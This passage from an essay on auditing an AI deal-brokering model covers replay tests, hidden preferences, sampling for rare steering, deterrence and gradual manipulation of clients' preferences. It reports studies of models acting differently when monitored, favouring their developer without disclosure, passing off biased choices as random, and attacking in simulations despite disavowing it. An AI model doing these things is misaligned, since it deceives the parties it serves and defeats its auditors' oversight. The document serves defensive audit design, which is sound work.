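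A model that deliberately acts differently when monitored can show just as little sign of it. In *Training Natural Schemers* (2026), researchers trained a model to do this, and it mentioned being tested in at most 1% of episodes, compared with 6% to 23% for the untrained model and a control.

### Tests built from real traffic

The best countermeasure is to build tests from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took de-identified ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. When they had GPT-5.2 judge whether transcripts came from tests, it classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from ordinary tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. The rate for the replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones.

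A replay test reruns a logged negotiation with a detail changed, so it should arouse less suspicion than an invented case. The changed detail has to fit the rest of the file, because a delivery firm whose name doesn't match its address could reveal the test. Auditors can also count how often the broker's output mentions a possible test and compare the rate in tests with the rate in live use, as the developer of the Beam model did in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). A large difference suggests that the tests look artificial, but the report acknowledges that a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

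The auditor can also rerun the broker on the unchanged files from real cases and compare the new menus with those the parties received. If, for example, 46% of the real menus put a fee-paying deal first but only 34% of the reruns do, something differs between live use and the test. One possibility is that the broker behaves better when it recognises a rerun.

A broker could also behave differently in tests and in live use for innocent reasons. Williams and colleagues predicted how often GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. They expected 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and found 35.2 after release, mainly because their test software didn't match the live system. A broker's prices and search tools could create similar differences. In a later experiment with coding agents, the researchers gave a simulator copies of the original files and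 records of past tool results. Another model, shown a real run and a simulated one, then mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% without those aids.

Outside auditors seldom have such material. When Williams and colleagues used a public collection of older chats, their predictions were typically off by a factor of 2.44 instead of 1.75. No comparable public collection of brokered negotiations seems to exist. Their method also replays only one reply, so it could miss a broker that steers only after a party has refused its first offer. To detect that, the auditor needs evidence from live negotiations, such as menus with an extra deal added at random.

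### Preferences that no test varies

A broker that always favours one kind of deal passes every identity-swap test. If it favours long contracts, swapping A's and B's names won't change its menu, and neither will moving the fee between two deals of the same length. The operator may profit from long contracts in a way its fee list doesn't show.

The preference could also come from the model itself. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 how likely the "AI bubble" was to pop, and mentioned that the user was thinking of investing in an AI company. Claude gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, its developer, than when it was OpenAI, and mostly didn't disclose this influence. An operator with no stake in either company could run a broker on such a model without knowing about the preference.

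Betley and colleagues found the effect because they changed the company's name. They point out that a model that gives the same answers to two versions of a question may be unbiased, or may just have no preference between those two versions. In their exploratory experiment, models also tried harder to complete a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. If a broker worked harder on some deals than on others, the result would look like an honest search that happened to succeed in one place and fail in another.

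To find a preference without guessing it beforehand, the auditor can compare many of the broker's menus with those from independent searches and look for terms the broker leaves out unusually often. This works well for simple preferences because there are few settings to check. A contract with 20 open terms and four settings for each has only 80 individual settings.

Combinations of settings are harder to check, because there are 3,040 pairs and about 73,000 sets of three. With the usual 5% threshold, testing all the pairs would produce about 150 false alarms for a neutral broker. The auditor would need a stricter threshold and a fresh set of negotiations to confirm any findings. The audit could still miss a preference for a rare combination, or a preference that the independent searchers share.

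### Rare or small steering

If a broker steers in 1% of negotiations, a random sample of 300 will very probably include at least one such case:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

But having the case in the sample isn't the same as recognising it. Suppose the auditor recognises a steered negotiation one time in five. The chance of recognising any in the sample falls to

1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.2)³⁰⁰ ≈ 45%,

and the auditor would need about 1,500 negotiations to bring it back to 95%. False alarms make matters worse. If the auditor also wrongly flags 5% of honest negotiations, the sample of 300 produces about 15 false flags and, on average, 0.6 correct ones. The auditor would then have to investigate about 25 flagged cases for each real one.

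A very large search can work when there is something definite to look for, as in Anthropic's search for break-ins by its models. A break-in over the internet involves contact with an outside computer, so the first stage could check 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that remained. A steered menu contains no comparable sign, since each deal on it may be reasonable.

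Auditors are more likely to catch steering if they sample where a broker would gain most from it. Suppose a broker steers 100 of 10,000 negotiations, all among the 500 largest contracts. A random sample of 300 negotiations would contain about three steered cases, while 300 drawn from the largest contracts would contain about 60. The auditor should still sample some of the other contracts, in case the steering follows a different pattern. Williams and colleagues suggest a similar approach for rare failures of AI models, correcting for the uneven sampling when they estimate the overall rate.

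This helps only if the auditor has some idea where to look. A broker that steered only for a particular combination of industry, season and contract type might do so a few times a year. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a test of one million. At that rate, the test would miss it about 90% of the time.

A broker can also steer often but only slightly, and if it is new or serves a narrow trade, it may not have handled enough negotiations for an audit to detect the steering.

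### Choosing among deals that every standard accepts

Many contracts have several good solutions. Two deals may both be efficient, score within a point of each other under the declared rule and appear on every independent searcher's menu. No auditor could reasonably object to either, but if the broker always chooses the one that pays its operator, the parties may lose a little each time.

The auditor has to allow some tolerance because nobody can measure the parties' gains exactly. Suppose the auditor accepts any deal that leaves B within 1 point of what the declared rule would give it, and the broker uses the whole allowance against B. Over 400 negotiations, parties in B's position lose a total of 400 points, yet every deal passes the check. The auditor should therefore check the average departure from the rule as well as the departure in each deal. Independent measurement errors largely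 cancel out over that many cases, so a steady loss of 1 point would be obvious.

Ordinary software, not the language model, should break exact ties at random, using a random number that neither the operator nor the parties control. When Betley and colleagues asked models to choose at random between two leisure activities for a user, several models' choices followed preferences they had stated separately. This continued even when the researchers gave the models a clock reading they could have used to randomize, and the models mostly presented their picks as random.

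The model could still influence which deals count as tied, for instance through the scores it assigns. Even when a tie is real, so the choice doesn't harm A or B, rival delivery firms lose business, and an audit designed to protect the parties wouldn't report that.

### Changing what the parties want

A broker that deals with the same company every week can also influence it more slowly, because every description and question can affect what the company considers important. Suppose each negotiation makes B value overnight delivery slightly more, so that B's gain from D2, the deal that uses the operator's delivery firm, rises by 0.25. Everything else in the five-deal example stays the same.

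| Negotiations so far | B's gain from D1 | B's gain from D2 | Nash rule chooses | Worst-off rule chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | D1 | D1 |
| 3 | 6 | 4.75 | D2 | D1 |
| 9 | 6 | 6.25 | D2 | D2 |

After nine negotiations, B prefers D2 to D1. It would say so to an independent interviewer, confirm its scores and choose D2 from a complete menu. The broker would then pass all the other tests, because they use B's current preferences as their baseline.

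The definition of steering has the same problem, because it holds the parties' wishes fixed. That is sensible for a single negotiation, but for a long relationship the auditor has to use the wishes the parties had at the start, before the broker could change them. An independent organisation could interview each company before its first negotiation and keep the answers.

A change in B's answers a year later still wouldn't prove much, because companies change their minds for good reasons. B may have tried overnight delivery and found it reduced waste. A better test would assign new customers at random to two brokers, one whose operator owns the delivery firm and one whose operator has no stake in it. The independent organisation would interview both groups again after a year and compare how much their priorities had changed. Nobody seems to have published such a trial.

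It would have to be fairly large. If the difference were as small as the 0.20-point rise in Bergen and Kraus's experiment, and companies' answers typically varied by 1 point, an 80% chance of detecting it would require

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.20² ≈ 390

companies in each group. Many operators don't have that many regular customers. The result would also include honest learning, since customers of the first broker would probably have used the delivery firm more often and know more about it. If both brokers ran on the same model and it pushed everyone in the same direction, the comparison would show nothing.

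### When the risk of detection is enough

Auditors don't need to catch every case if the prospect of getting caught makes steering unprofitable. Tax authorities rely on the same principle. An operator that cares only about money will stop when

p × F > G,

where G is what it earns from steering, p is the chance that an audit exposes it and F is the penalty. Suppose steering brings in 1,000 extra deals a year at $500 each, or $500,000. If each yearly audit has a 22% chance of exposing it, the penalty has to be more than about $2.3 million. If the chance is only 5%, the penalty has to exceed $10 million. Repeated audits help, because an operator that faces a 22% risk every year has a 71% chance of getting caught within five years.

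This argument is fairly strong for an established company with assets and a reputation to lose. It is weaker for a small operator that could go bankrupt instead of paying, or whose managers expect to leave before an audit. Large penalties also require reliable findings. If an audit wrongly accuses 5% of honest operators, an honest operator would lose about $115,000 a year on average to a $2.3 million penalty. An operator that fails an audit should therefore get a second, independent one before anyone imposes the full penalty.

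Deterrence also depends on the operator knowing about the steering. If the broker acquired a preference by accident in training, the operator isn't choosing to steer and can't be deterred from it. But if the operator has to pay for steering whatever the cause, it has a good reason to look for such preferences before an auditor does.

A model with aims of its own would be different, because a fine takes nothing from the model. Nobody seems to have shown that a broker in use has such aims, but a few findings suggest how models might respond to oversight. In Garg and colleagues' experiment, telling models that their responses were logged to improve the service raised refusals of harmful requests by only 2.5 percentage points. When the notice added that a safety team reviewed the logs, the increase was 7.1 points. A notice about review may therefore make a model more careful, but these were modest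 changes in refusal rates, and the experiment didn't involve models pursuing hidden aims.

The reasons models give for not attacking also matter, because a practical obstacle restrains a model only until it finds a way around it. In Järviniemi and colleagues' simulations, Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and several others mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or outside their task. Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, such as failing to open an email account. The researchers concluded that these models might attack more often where it was easier.

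Asking a model what it would do can't replace observing its behaviour. When researchers added enough evidence to Mythos 5's notes, it usually said that its planned attack would harm a real person. When they let it continue the task with the same notes, it attacked in every run they observed. Even after they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. A broker's assurance that it would never favour its operator deserves similar caution.

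Retraining is the closest thing to a penalty for a model, but it can make the audit less reliable. OpenAI reported that training its o3 model to reason about rules against scheming reduced covert actions from 13% to 0.4% across a range of tests. It warned that rare serious failures remained and that the models' growing ability to recognise tests may have affected the results. If an operator retrains its broker until the broker passes an audit, it may have stopped steering or only learned what the audit measures. The auditor should keep some tests that the operator never uses in training.

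If a model might have its own aims, that is another reason to have ordinary software run the search, apply the declared rule and break ties. The model would still choose the questions and the wording.

### How the tests support one another

Steering that one test misses often shows up in another. If a broker steers in live use but not in reruns, the reruns won't match the menus that A and B saved. If it steers in both, moving the fee should change its proposals. If its preference has nothing to do with the fee, independent searches can reveal the deals it keeps leaving out. And if it shows every good deal but describes them unevenly, the parties will choose differently after reading neutral rewrites.

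A broker that passed all of these tests would have much less room to steer, but it could still do so rarely or slightly, choose among nearly equal deals, or gradually change what its regular customers want.

The tests share some weaknesses, though, so their combined catch rate can't be calculated as if they failed independently. If three tests catch 60%, 50% and 40% of steering and their failures are independent, only 12% escapes all three (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6). But if 30% of steering is of a kind that none of them can detect, and their failures are independent for the rest, about 31% escapes, even though each test's own catch rate is the same. Adding more tests with the same weakness would never reduce that below 30%.

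The table lists three conditions that a test may need in order to work.

| Test | Does the broker's record of the parties' wishes have to be right? | Does the broker have to treat a test like real use? | Does the auditor have to know what the operator gains from? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the fee in a rerun | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independent searches | Yes | No | No |
| Neutral rewrites | Yes | No | No |
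| Comparison with the declared rule | Yes | No | No |
| Extra deals at random in live use | Partly | No | No |

The last three tests and the independent searches can use what the broker did with real customers, so their results needn't depend on how it behaves when it is being tested. The auditor needs to know the operator's interests only to establish the cause of a problem these tests find.

More of the tests depend on the first condition than on any other. If the broker asked the wrong questions or recorded the answers wrongly, four of the five tests start from the same mistake. Adding deals at random is less vulnerable because real parties decide which deal they prefer, although the searcher may have used the same faulty information to find the extra deal. An auditor who can add only one thing to a set of replay tests and searches should probably choose independent interviews with the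 parties, since these would correct the information the other tests start from. The first interview should take place before the broker has spoken to the parties, because an auditor can't use later ones to separate what a party wanted from what the broker taught it to want.
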